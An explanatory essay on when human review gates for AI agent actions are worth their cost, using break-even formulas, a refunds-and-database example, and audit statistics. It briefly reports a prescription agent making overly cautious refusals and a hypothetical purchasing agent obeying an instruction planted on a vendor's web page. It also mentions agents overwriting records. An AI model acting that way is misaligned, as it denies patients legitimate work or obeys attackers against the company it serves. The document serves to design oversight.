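# When human review of an AI agent's action is worth its cost: error probability, blast radius and the break-even point

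## What a review gate does and what it costs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can use tools to do things like run a command, send a message, pay out money or change a record. A human review gate makes the agent wait for a person's approval before such an action takes effect. The gate stops some wrong actions, but it also takes up a reviewer's time on every action that reaches it, and most of those actions would have been right anyway. A gate is worth having if the larger losses it occasionally prevents outweigh the small but recurring cost of review.

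Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by their tools, and in practice an action is usually a *tool call*. The language model writes out the name of a tool and the values to use with it, for instance "issue refund", an order number and an amount, and ordinary software then carries out the call. Nothing outside the model changes until that software runs, so a review gate sits between the model's proposal and its execution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, quoted in Mondaq's *Managing Agentic AI In Real‑World Use*, similarly describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does harm only if somebody acts on it, an agent's wrong refund leaves the account as soon as the software carries out the call.

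An imaginary company has one operations agent. On an ordinary day, the agent makes 2,000 edits to internal drafts, issues 300 customer refunds and makes 5 changes to the production database, which stores the live orders and accounts that the company's website runs on. A wrong edit leaves a mistake in a document only staff can see. A wrong refund pays the wrong person or the wrong amount. A wrong database change can corrupt every customer's records at once. Each of these 2,305 actions can either wait at a gate or run without prior approval, as an *ungated action*.

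### From proposal to execution

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes an $85 refund. LangChain's *human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, sets out what happens next if refunds have a gate:

1. The software compares the proposed call with a policy that lists which tools need approval.
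2. If the call matches, the software halts the agent and saves its state, so that the work can resume later from the same point.
3. A person reads the proposal and approves it, edits it or rejects it with a comment.
4. The software runs the approved or edited call. After a rejection it skips the call and passes the comment back to the model, which can try something else.

The policy can require review for only some actions. In LangChain's example, the agent reads data without stopping but has to wait for review before writing a file or running a database command. A developer can also make the pause depend on the values in the call, so the company could hold only refunds above a certain amount.

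How well the reviewer can check the action at the third step depends largely on what she sees. A screen that shows only "refund $85, order 4417" gives her almost nothing to check. If it also shows the customer's message and the order history, she may notice that the company already refunded this lamp last week. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's cloud guidance for agent builders, treats showing only the action as a design fault and asks for the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences as well. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky proposes that the approval screen show the recipient, the exact change, the affected records and the money at stake.

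Approval also has to be limited to the action that the person saw. Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. He argues that the earlier approval should lapse and the agent should ask again. A reviewer's decision can also be lost when the agent resumes. According to LangChain's documentation, if a developer has written a condition for pausing, the software tests it again at that point. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it.

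Reviewers sometimes don't respond, so AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. The customer with the broken lamp then has to wait for her money, and that delay is a drawback of the gate.

### A certain cost against an occasional loss

The *review cost* (c) of an action includes the reviewer's time, the interruption to her other work and the delay to the action. The company incurs it whether the action was right or wrong. It can be the largest expense in running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25 per cent for the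 language model's processing charges. The estimate covers one agent and is reported second-hand, so the ratio may not hold for others. Reviewers' attention is also limited, whatever they are paid. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module and so has less capacity left for the fragile one.

The other side of the comparison depends on two quantities. The *error probability* (p) is the chance that a proposed action of a given kind is wrong. The *loss* (L) is the damage left by a wrong action that goes through, after whatever recovery is possible. Multiplying them gives the *expected loss*, the average loss from one ungated action.

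If 1 in 100 invoices sent by an agent has a wrong amount, and each wrong invoice costs the company $200, the expected loss is 0.01 × $200, or $2 per invoice. Across 10,000 invoices, the company should expect about 100 errors and about $20,000 in losses. If reviewing an invoice costs $1.50, reviewing all 10,000 costs $15,000. Averaging the losses from occasional errors over all invoices lets the company compare them with the cost of reviewing each one.

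The comparison relies on repetition. Over thousands of invoices, the actual total will usually be close to the expected one. A system with five database changes a day may run for years without a disaster and then have one, so an average is a less reliable guide there.

A $1.50 review avoids the full $2 of loss per invoice only if the reviewer finds every error. The *catch rate* (d) is the share of wrong actions that she stops. If she stops 70 per cent of them, the gate prevents $1.40 of loss per invoice, so the company loses ten cents on each review, plus the cost of correcting the invoices she sends back. Ignoring those corrections, the gate breaks even at a catch rate of 75 per cent. For a fixed catch rate, the same comparison gives a break-even error probability, above which the gate saves more than it costs.

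Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, build a cost model for agents on the same comparison, setting the cost of reviewing one action against the expected harm from one unreviewed action. As long as errors do not spread from one action to the next, the cheapest policy in their model is to review everything if the harm is larger than the review cost, and otherwise to review nothing. Their formula assigns no loss to reviewed actions, which implicitly assumes a catch rate of 100 per cent. They also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so a company would have to supply its own numbers.

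### Gating everything and gating nothing

An all-or-nothing answer can be right for one kind of action. It goes badly wrong when a company applies it to a whole agent.

If the operations agent had to wait for approval on all 2,305 daily actions, and each review took only a minute, the reviews would take more than 38 hours a day. That is the work of nearly five full-time people, who would spend close to seven-eighths of their time on draft edits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that this arrangement gives up much of the efficiency that delegation was meant to provide, and that reviews can get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when users click approve by reflex. This can weaken review of the five database changes, which most need a careful reader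 but arrive in the same queue as 2,300 other requests.

Without review gates, there is no review cost, but every wrong action goes through. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) gives examples such as code that overwrites critical records and transactions that send funds to the wrong place. An agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review.

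*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a company cannot just test an agent thoroughly beforehand and then leave it alone. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing long sequences costs more than most companies can afford. This is a good argument for some check while the agent is running, but it does not show that a person must approve each action.

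According to Anthropic, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems reasonable for code that a programmer can change back, but an interruption may come too late to stop a refund or a deletion.

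### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

Most published advice avoids both extremes by sorting actions by reversibility and impact. *Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost the company can restore the state before the action. Impact includes the *blast radius*, which is how many records, users, systems or dollars a single wrong action can affect. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses these criteria to define three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own; medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified; high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

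Huang and Zhou use the same two dimensions, but their software also blocks dangerous actions. It lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, relies mainly on reversibility. Developers mark each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling a page never does. For a click, which may or may not be reversible, a second language model determines whether approval is needed. Financial regulators are moving in a similar direction. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, wants firms to define risk-based conditions under which an agent must seek human approval.

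The method has real advantages. A team can apply it in an afternoon, before it has any data on errors, and it clears away a great deal. In Anthropic's sample of roughly a million tool calls, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though Claude itself did the classifying and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. For the operations agent the sorting looks like this:

| Action | Number per day | Can the company undo it? | Reach of one wrong action | Usual treatment |
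|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to an internal draft | 2,000 | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | One document | Run ungated |
| Customer refund | 300 | Partly, if the customer returns the money | One payment | Unclear |
| Production database change | 5 | Sometimes, from a backup and with delay | Possibly every customer | Gate |

The refunds, on which a company would most want advice, fall between the three tiers of AWS's reliability guidance. For the drafts, AWS's reliability and security guidance conflict. The reliability guidance would let a low-risk, reversible edit run without approval. The security guidance lets an agent read on its own but calls for one reviewer's approval on low-risk writes, which include edits to a draft. The company would therefore need 2,000 approvals a day for drafts under the security guidance and none under the reliability guidance.

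Neither document offers a way to settle the matter, because reversibility and impact describe only the loss from an error, not its probability. Refunds for cancelled orders might go wrong once in 1,000 times and refunds for disputed damage once in 20. If the amounts are similar, both belong in the same cell of the table, yet the expected loss on the disputed ones is fifty times as high. Review cost is also missing, and it varies, since one refund may take a glance to check and another a phone call to the warehouse. The catch rate is missing too, and without it nobody can tell how much of the loss a gate would prevent.

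Some rules include some of the factors that determine whether review is worth its cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, has the agent stop for a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible or when the cost exceeds a spending limit. The first condition uses something close to error probability. But any one condition is enough to require approval, so an irreversible $3 purchase must wait however likely the agent is to get it right. The rule also leaves out the cost of the review and how often the reviewer is correct.

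Either omission can reverse the answer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tests policies for handing uncertain cases to a human reviewer, using an environmental classification task and a simulated reviewer. When a missed case cost 5 units, its review policy cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). When a missed case cost 100 units, the same policy cost 78.4 per cent less than full automation. Classifying cases is simpler than supervising an agent's actions, so these figures do not carry over to refunds or databases, but the study also shows how a reviewer's mistakes can matter. Without review, the system was right in 92.7 per cent of cases. When cases were handed over without allowing for the reviewer's mistakes, a reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time raised accuracy to 93.6 per cent, while one who was right 90 per cent of the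 time lowered it to 91.3 per cent.

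## Calculating the break-even point

Calculating the *break-even error probability* (p*) for a type of action requires a few lines of algebra and a full list of the costs of human review.

### The cost with and without a gate

Without a gate, the average cost per action is the expected loss, pL.

With a gate, there are four costs:

1. Every action incurs the review cost, c.
2. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong actions. On average this costs p(1 − d)L per action.
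3. The errors she catches still need correcting. Somebody has to find the right amount for the refund, or the agent has to try again. If each correction has a *repair cost* of R, the average is pdR.
4. She stops some actions that were right. The *false rejection rate* (f) is the share of correct actions that she wrongly stops. Each one costs w, for instance the time of a support worker who answers a customer whose refund never came. On average this costs (1 − p)fw.

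The gate is worth having when the ungated cost is larger than these four together:

pL > c + p(1 − d)L + pdR + (1 − p)fw

Errors that slip past the reviewer cost the same as they would without her, so p(1 − d)L can come off both sides. That leaves the loss she prevents on the left:

pdL > c + pdR + (1 − p)fw

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives

p × [d(L − R) + fw] > c + fw

and dividing by the bracket gives the break-even point:

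p* = (c + fw) / (d(L − R) + fw)

The division assumes that correcting a caught error costs less than letting it through. If it costs more, no gate can pay.

When corrections cost nothing and the reviewer never stops a correct action, R and f are zero and the formula shrinks to

p* = c / (dL)

Here dL is the average amount a review saves when the action is wrong. If a review costs $1 and saves an average of $50 on a wrong action, reviews pay for themselves when at least 1 action in 50 is wrong.

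In the short formula, doubling the review cost doubles p*, while doubling either the loss or the catch rate halves it. Catching twice as many errors therefore lowers p* as much as halving the review cost. But the catch rate cannot exceed 1, so if a reviewer already catches 60 per cent of errors, catching all of them would lower p* by only 40 per cent. The loss has no upper limit, and it can differ by a factor of thousands between two actions of the same agent.

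If p* is above 1, review costs more than it saves, however often the agent is wrong. Suppose a wrong action costs $1.50, a review costs $1 and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors. Even if every action were wrong, each review would save only 90 cents on average. In the full formula, p* exceeds 1 whenever c is greater than d(L − R). False rejections don't affect this limit, because an agent that is always wrong produces no correct actions to reject.

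### Drafts, refunds and database changes

For the operations agent, the following numbers are assumptions, with R and f at zero for now.

| Action | Error probability (p) | Loss (L) | Review cost (c) | Catch rate (d) | Average saving per review (pdL) | Break-even point (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft edit | 2% | $5 | $1 | 0.6 | $0.06 | 33% |
| Refund | 1% | Varies | $2 | 0.6 | 0.6% of the loss | Depends on the loss |
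| Database change | 0.5% | $60,000 | $40 | 0.7 | $210 | 0.095% |

The agent gets draft edits wrong four times as often as database changes, but human review is much harder to justify for the draft edits. Reviewing all 2,000 edits would cost $2,000 a day and prevent $120 of losses. The agent would have to get one edit in three wrong for the reviews to break even.

For the five database changes, the reviews cost $200 a day and prevent an average of $1,050 in losses. The break-even point is a little under 1 error in 1,000 changes. The agent currently makes 5 in 1,000, so its error rate would have to fall to about a fifth of its current level before the company should remove the gate.

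The loss from a wrong refund depends on the amount, so the company can solve the formula for the loss at which a gate breaks even. With p at 1 per cent, this is L = c / (pd) = $2 / 0.006, or about $333. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount, the company should hold refunds above $333 for review and let smaller ones run. Reviewing the $85 refund for the broken lamp would save 51 cents on average and cost $2. The company could write the $333 cutoff into its approval policy.

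### When the reviewer stops correct actions

A $400 refund narrowly passes the test above, because the review saves $2.40 on average and costs $2. Now suppose the reviewer also stops 5 per cent of correct refunds, and each stopped refund costs $20 in follow-up messages and staff time.

Out of 300 such refunds, 3 are wrong and 297 are right. The reviewer catches about 2 of the wrong ones and stops about 15 of the right ones. Most of the refunds she stops are right because right refunds are so much more common, even though she is much more likely to stop a given wrong refund than a given right one. False rejections raise the average cost of a review by 99 cents to $2.99, and the gate now costs more than it saves. The cutoff for refunds rises from $333 to about $498.

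A repair cost of $10 would raise the cutoff by another $10, to $508. With all of these costs included, the break-even point for a $400 refund is 1.28 per cent. It responds to changes in the inputs as follows:

| Change to one input | New break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 1.28% |
| Review cost doubles to $4 | 2.13% |
| Loss doubles to $800 | 0.63% |
| Catch rate rises from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 | 0.77% |
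| Repair cost doubles to $20 | 1.31% |
| False rejection rate doubles to 10%, or the cost of each doubles to $40 | 1.69% |

The repair cost hardly matters here because it is small compared with the loss. False rejections matter more, but a company could easily overlook them because a reviewer who stops a doubtful refund appears to be doing her job.

The database gate would still be worth its cost with many more false rejections. If the reviewer wrongly stopped 1 in 10 correct changes, and each delay cost $500, the average cost of a review would rise from $40 to about $90, still well below the $210 it saves.

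### Why the answer is all or nothing

If the company reviewed a random half of the database changes, it would pay half the review cost and prevent half the preventable loss, so its average gain would be $85 per change instead of $170. The total cost changes linearly with the share of changes randomly selected for review, so it is lowest when the company reviews either all of them or none.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming reached the same conclusion about inspecting incoming factory parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), where he set out an "all-or-none" rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule with two of his examples. In the first, a television maker bought circuits of which 15 in 100,000 were defective. Testing a circuit cost $0.30, and taking apart and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30. The break-even point was therefore 1 defect in 100,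 far above the actual rate, but the company tested every circuit. With 60 circuits in each set, it wasted $17.76 per television. In the second, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even point was 1 mistake in 2,000 transactions and the actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

Deming's rule is a special case of the formula above. He assumes that a test finds every defective part and never fails a good one, so d is 1 and f is 0. The factory must replace a defective part whether it finds the defect early or late, so the price of the new part is included in both L and R and cancels out. The break-even point is then the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of taking the finished product apart to repair it.

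The line is straight only if each review costs the same regardless of how many there are, the company can't tell in advance which actions are more likely to be wrong, and the error probability is known and steady. SPC for Excel adds that a factory that stops inspecting still has to test enough parts to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable. The same caution applies to an agent, because its error rate may change after an update to its language model.

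Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection work in manufacturing, compared the rule with several factory cases. The rule matched practice in these cases, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of them, the process went a long time without improving and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, although Deming regarded such inspection as a temporary measure that a factory should be able to stop once its process improved. A company that requires human review of database changes "until the agent gets better" may likewise have to keep reviewing them for years.

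Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's formula as logically sound but objects that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to quantify. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, and it grows the further the part travels before someone finds the fault. A defective part causes a disruption if it fails on the assembly line, but may harm a customer if it reaches the market.

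The same objection applies to L for an agent. A wrong estimate of L shifts p* in proportion, and $60,000 for a bad database change is at best an informed guess. But with the other numbers unchanged, the database gate pays for itself as long as the loss is above about $11,400, and a gate on drafts would do so only if a wrong edit cost more than about $83. The database estimate could be five times too high and the draft estimate sixteen times too low without changing either decision. Baudin's criticism matters more in close cases. If a wrongly paid $250 refund also makes the company a target for fraudsters, the true loss may be well above the $333 cutoff.

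### Judging actions one at a time

An all-or-none rule treats every refund as equally likely to be wrong, but the company often knows that some are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose each of the 300 refunds would lose $200 if wrong. The break-even point is then 1.67 per cent, and the average error probability is 1 per cent, so the company should review none of them.

But suppose 55 of the refunds are for disputed damage and go wrong 1 time in 20, while the other 245 are for cancelled orders and go wrong 1 time in 1,000. The average error rate is still 1 per cent. Reviewing only the disputed refunds costs $110 a day and saves $330 in losses, while reviewing all 300 costs $600 and saves about $359. The best policy is now to review all of the disputed refunds and none of those for cancelled orders.

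Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, applied this idea to individual cases. He asked when a pattern recognition system, a program that assigns inputs to classes, should "reject" an input, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises his cost-based rule, which is to decline when the expected loss from answering for that input exceeds the fixed cost of declining. If declining means sending the case to a reviewer who costs c and misses a share 1 − d of the errors, the cost of declining becomes c + p(1 − d)L. The program should then decline when p exceeds c / (dL), which is the same break-even point as before.

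The rule needs a good estimate of p for each case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results in classifying remote-sensing images. This is a reason to be wary of using one confidence cutoff for all of an agent's actions, and the difference in losses between actions is another.

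Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A field on a document, such as the total due, has a probability q of being correct. Accepting it without review costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + rL, where r is the probability that the field is still wrong afterwards. Review is therefore cheaper when

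q < 1 − r − c/L

Since q is 1 − p, this is the same as p > r + c/L.

Lonkar assumes that the error rate remaining after review is r, whatever it was before. The formula above uses a catch rate d instead, so the remaining error rate is p(1 − d), which falls as the agent improves. The two rules agree if r equals p(1 − d), but otherwise they can lead to opposite decisions about review.

For the database changes, a catch rate of 0.7 leaves 0.15 per cent of actions wrong after review. Suppose the agent improves until only 0.15 per cent of its proposals are wrong before review. If the catch rate is still 0.7, a review saves $63 and costs $40, so the gate should stay. If r, the error rate after review, is instead fixed at 0.15 per cent, a review removes no errors and the $40 is wasted. Fixing r puts the break-even point at 0.22 per cent, more than twice the 0.095 per cent that the catch rate gives.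 If the agent improved further, a fixed r would imply that reviews add errors.

The right version depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a database change cannot make it worse, so a catch rate describes her better. A reviewer who retypes an invoice total can introduce a mistake, and Lonkar acknowledges that a practical model may have to account for errors introduced during review. A gate that lets the reviewer edit the proposed action, as LangChain's does, may need some of both versions. Lonkar's rule is theoretical and includes no measurements of real reviewers, so it does not establish how large r is in practice.

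### What the reviewer's answer can change

A review can also be thought of as buying information. The company pays $40 to learn what a reviewer thinks of a database change before deciding whether to run it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for measuring the value of information as the expected monetary benefit of learning the answer before choosing, and Howard (1967) for defining it as the most a person should pay to learn the answer.

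*The Value of Information and Control*, a chapter from a textbook on artificial intelligence, works through a decision about taking an umbrella. The best plan scores 77 units of value with an ordinary forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather. Perfect information is therefore worth 14 units, which is the most that any better forecast could add.

Even a perfect review can save no more than the expected loss from an action, which is $300 for a database change and ten cents for a draft edit. Reviewing a draft costs $1, so training reviewers to read drafts more carefully would not make the review worthwhile. The review would have to cost less than ten cents.

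The chapter also points out that information is worth nothing if the best decision is the same whatever the answer. A manager who approves every request changes no decisions, so her reviews have no value, however carefully she reads. Her reviews also have no value when her answer ought not to change the decision. For a $100 refund, with the earlier 5 per cent false rejection rate and $20 cost, stopping wrong refunds saves an average of 60 cents per review, but stopping correct ones costs 99 cents. The company would therefore do better to pay the refund even when the reviewer rejects it.

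In the textbook's setting, information never has a negative value because the decision-maker can always ignore it, but a rejection at a review gate usually blocks the action. For the $100 refund, the gate therefore loses the company 39 cents per action even if the reviewer's time is free. To avoid that loss, the company would have to reduce false rejections or treat the reviewer's opinion as advice.

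### Acting, asking or leaving it alone

The calculation so far assumes that the agent's action goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. The company can also decide not to attempt the action. This is the best choice when the action is worth less than it would cost with or without review, whichever is cheaper.

An ungated database change has an expected loss of $300. With a gate, the expected total cost is c + p(1 − d)L, which is $40 for the review plus $90 for the errors that the reviewer misses, or $130. The gate is better, but a change that brings in less than $130 on average should not be made even with a gate. For example, renaming a column to make an internal report tidier might be worth $50, in which case the company would lose an average of $80 with a gate and $250 without one. The break-even point only compares a gate with no gate, so it does not show whether the change is worth making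 at all.

Making no change becomes more attractive as the agent becomes less reliable. Suppose a correct database change is worth $1,000 and a wrong one brings no benefit. If fewer than 0.095 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong, the company should let them run without review. Between 0.095 per cent and about 5 per cent, a person should review each proposal before it runs. Above 5 per cent, even the reviewed changes lose money on average, and the company should stop using the agent for this work or give the task to a person.

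In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out the same three-way choice for an early software assistant. His Microsoft prototype, LookOut, read an incoming email and used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz's team had first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages.

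Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the software did and what the user wanted. Acting is best when the user wants the appointment and worst when she doesn't. Asking falls in between, since it takes her a moment either way but avoids the worst outcome. These values produce two thresholds, which can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose an unwanted appointment causes 4 units of annoyance, failing to offer a wanted one causes 6, and a question always causes 1. Doing nothing causes the least expected annoyance while the probability that she wants the appointment is below about 17 per cent. Asking is best from there to 75 per cent, and acting is best above that. If the software could not ask, a single threshold at 40 per cent would separate doing nothing from acting.

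These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the software should be surer before it acts. It can act with less certainty when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Similarly, a faulty database change that would go unnoticed on a quiet night could stop thousands of orders during a sale, so the company could reasonably let the change run that night but hold it for review during the sale.

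LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves instead of entering costs. Horvitz observes that choosing a threshold still involves an implicit judgement about costs and benefits. A company can use the same reasoning to check an existing rule. If it holds refunds above $500 for review, each review costs $2 and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, the $500 cutoff makes sense only if about 1 refund in 150 is wrong. If the records show that 1 in 20 is wrong, the cutoff should be about $67.

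## Estimating how often an action is wrong

The error probabilities in the running example, such as 1 per cent for refunds, were assumptions. A company can replace them with estimates by defining what an error is, checking a random sample of its agent's past actions and counting the errors. The sample has to be large enough for the decision that depends on it. A handful of checks is enough for draft edits, but the company would need thousands for database changes.

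### Deciding what counts as an error

Utah is running a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when physicians were still checking the agent's work. They agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the request. If a renewal counts as right whenever either physician found it appropriate, 97 per cent were right. The error probability is therefore 9 per cent if only the first physician's judgement counts and 3 per cent if either physician's approval is enough. At 3 per cent, the loss from a wrong renewal would have to be three times as large for a gate to break even.

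The agent also declined to renew 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those refusals overly cautious. A needless refusal is also a mistake, but its consequences differ from those of an improper renewal, so the two need separate counts. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report physicians' agreement with acceptances and refusals separately.

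*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, counts anything "the task's owner would send back" as a defect. An independent auditor looks for defects in the finished work without knowing whether AI helped produce it. The operations company could similarly hide from its auditor whether a reviewer had approved a refund, since she might otherwise defer to the approval.

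The definition of a wrong action also has to match the loss. Suppose the agent pays the right refund but skips the order history, which it was instructed to read first. If L is the money paid out wrongly, this refund should not count towards p, because no money was lost. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for working out how much human review an agent needs. A company using it decides before testing whether a correct result reached by a faulty procedure counts as a pass. If it decided afterwards, it could choose whichever definition gave the rate it wanted.

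### Auditing a random sample

To estimate p for refunds, the company takes a random sample of past refunds. An auditor compares each one with the order and the customer's message and counts the wrong ones. The audit comes too late to prevent those errors, but the auditor can take her time and use information that arrived after the refund, such as a returned parcel.

Counting complaints is easier but much less reliable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 breakdowns between programmers and coding agents in 20,574 recorded sessions, but it includes only those in which the programmer objected or corrected the agent in the chat. It misses cases where the programmer fixed the code without comment. Refund complaints would likewise mostly reveal underpayments, because customers who receive too much mostly don't report it.

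Suppose the auditor checks 300 refunds and finds 3 wrong. The estimated error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be higher. To see how much higher, the auditor can calculate an *upper confidence bound*. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer errors only 5 per cent of the time, which is about 2.6 per cent. Review breaks even on a refund of $333 if the error rate is 1 per cent, and on a refund of about $130 if it is 2.6 per cent. For refunds between those amounts, the auditor can't yet tell whether review is worth its cost.

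Chatrath and colleagues apply the same caution to whole systems. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records to see whether each could reach 76 per cent reliability if a human reviewed some of its answers. One combination of agent and human review scored 76.2 per cent but failed because its lower confidence bound, 72.5 per cent, was below the target.

### How many clean audits it takes to remove a gate

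If an audit finds no errors, the estimate is zero, which is obviously too good to be true. The upper bound is still informative. When each action has probability p of being wrong, the chance that k audited actions are all correct is (1 − p)^k. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives k × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

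p ≈ 3/k

Under the *rule of three*, if n audits find no errors, the error probability p is below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. That is about 3 per cent after 100 clean audits and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Lijo, who credits the result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), uses it to calculate how many clean audits a person needs before she can stop checking an AI's work. In his example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are defective, and showing that takes 352 clean drafts.

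For the operations agent, the number of clean audits follows from the break-even point p*:

| Action | Break-even point (p*) | Clean audits needed | Time at current volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft edit | 33% | 8 | Less than a day |
| $85 refund | 3.9% | 75 | Depends on how many refunds are this size |
| Database change | 0.095% | About 3,150 | 630 days |

A larger loss lowers p*, so more audits are needed to show that the error rate is below it, and the actions with the largest losses are often rare. The company can find out within a day that draft edits need no gate, but showing the same for database changes would take 3,150 changes without an error, or almost two years. One error in that time would raise the requirement to about 5,000 changes, or 1,000 days. Even an agent whose true error rate was half of p* would have only about a 22 per cent chance of making 3,150 changes without an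 error.

These figures are still too optimistic because the auditor can miss errors. If she finds 70 per cent of them, 3,150 clean audits show only that p is below 0.136 per cent, and that limit is above the break-even point. She would need 4,500 clean audits, or 900 days, to show that p is below the break-even point. This correction depends on knowing what share of errors she misses, which the company can measure by planting errors for her to find.

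If the auditor is the reviewer at the gate, the company doesn't need to estimate p and d separately. Leaving aside repairs and false rejections, the gate is worth its cost when pdL is larger than c, and pd is the share of changes that she correctly stops, which the company can take from the gate's log. At $40 a review and $60,000 a loss, the gate breaks even if she correctly stops 1 change in 1,500. Ruling out a share that high also takes 4,500 clean reviews.

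### Combining a few audits with earlier evidence

After 20 clean database changes, the observed error rate is zero and the upper bound is about 14 per cent, and neither figure is much help. The company may have other evidence, for instance that the agent got 1 change in 200 wrong on a test copy of the database. It can combine this evidence with the audit results using a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each error probability is. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of the curve and work like counts of wrong and right actions, so its average is a / (a + b). The curve before the audits is the company's *prior*. The company then adds 1 to a for each wrong action it finds and 1 to b for each right one.

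Here the prior has a = 1 and b = 199, so its average is 0.5 per cent. After 20 clean changes, the average is 1/220, or 0.45 per cent, which is a more sensible estimate than zero or 14 per cent. The average falls to the break-even point of 1 in 1,050 after 850 clean changes, or 170 days.

That is far fewer than 3,150, mostly because the standard is lower. The company now requires only that its average estimate of p is no higher than p*. If it still wanted to be 95 per cent sure, the prior would reduce the requirement only to about 2,950.

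The lower standard is right for comparing average costs, because the expected loss is proportional to p. However, the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the company gave its earlier evidence the weight of only 20 actions, with the same average of 0.5 per cent (a = 0.1, b = 19.9). The average would then reach the break-even point after 85 clean changes, because this prior puts most of its probability near zero and a short clean run moves even more of it there. Eighty-five changes are weak evidence for removing a gate when an error costs $60,000, so a company that relies on a prior should check whether other reasonable priors lead to the same decision.

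### When errors fall on the expensive actions

An average error rate can hide large differences between parts of an agent's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured mistakes inside AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia. The mistake rate was 3.8 per cent when a component extracted passages from single documents and 62.0 per cent when it summarised all the documents a search returned.

For a review gate, the important question is whether the errors fall on the actions with the largest losses. The expected loss per action is the average of p times L, and this can differ from the average p times the average L:

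average of pL = (average p) × (average L) + covariance of p and L

The covariance is positive when costly actions are also more likely to be wrong, and negative when they are less likely to be wrong.

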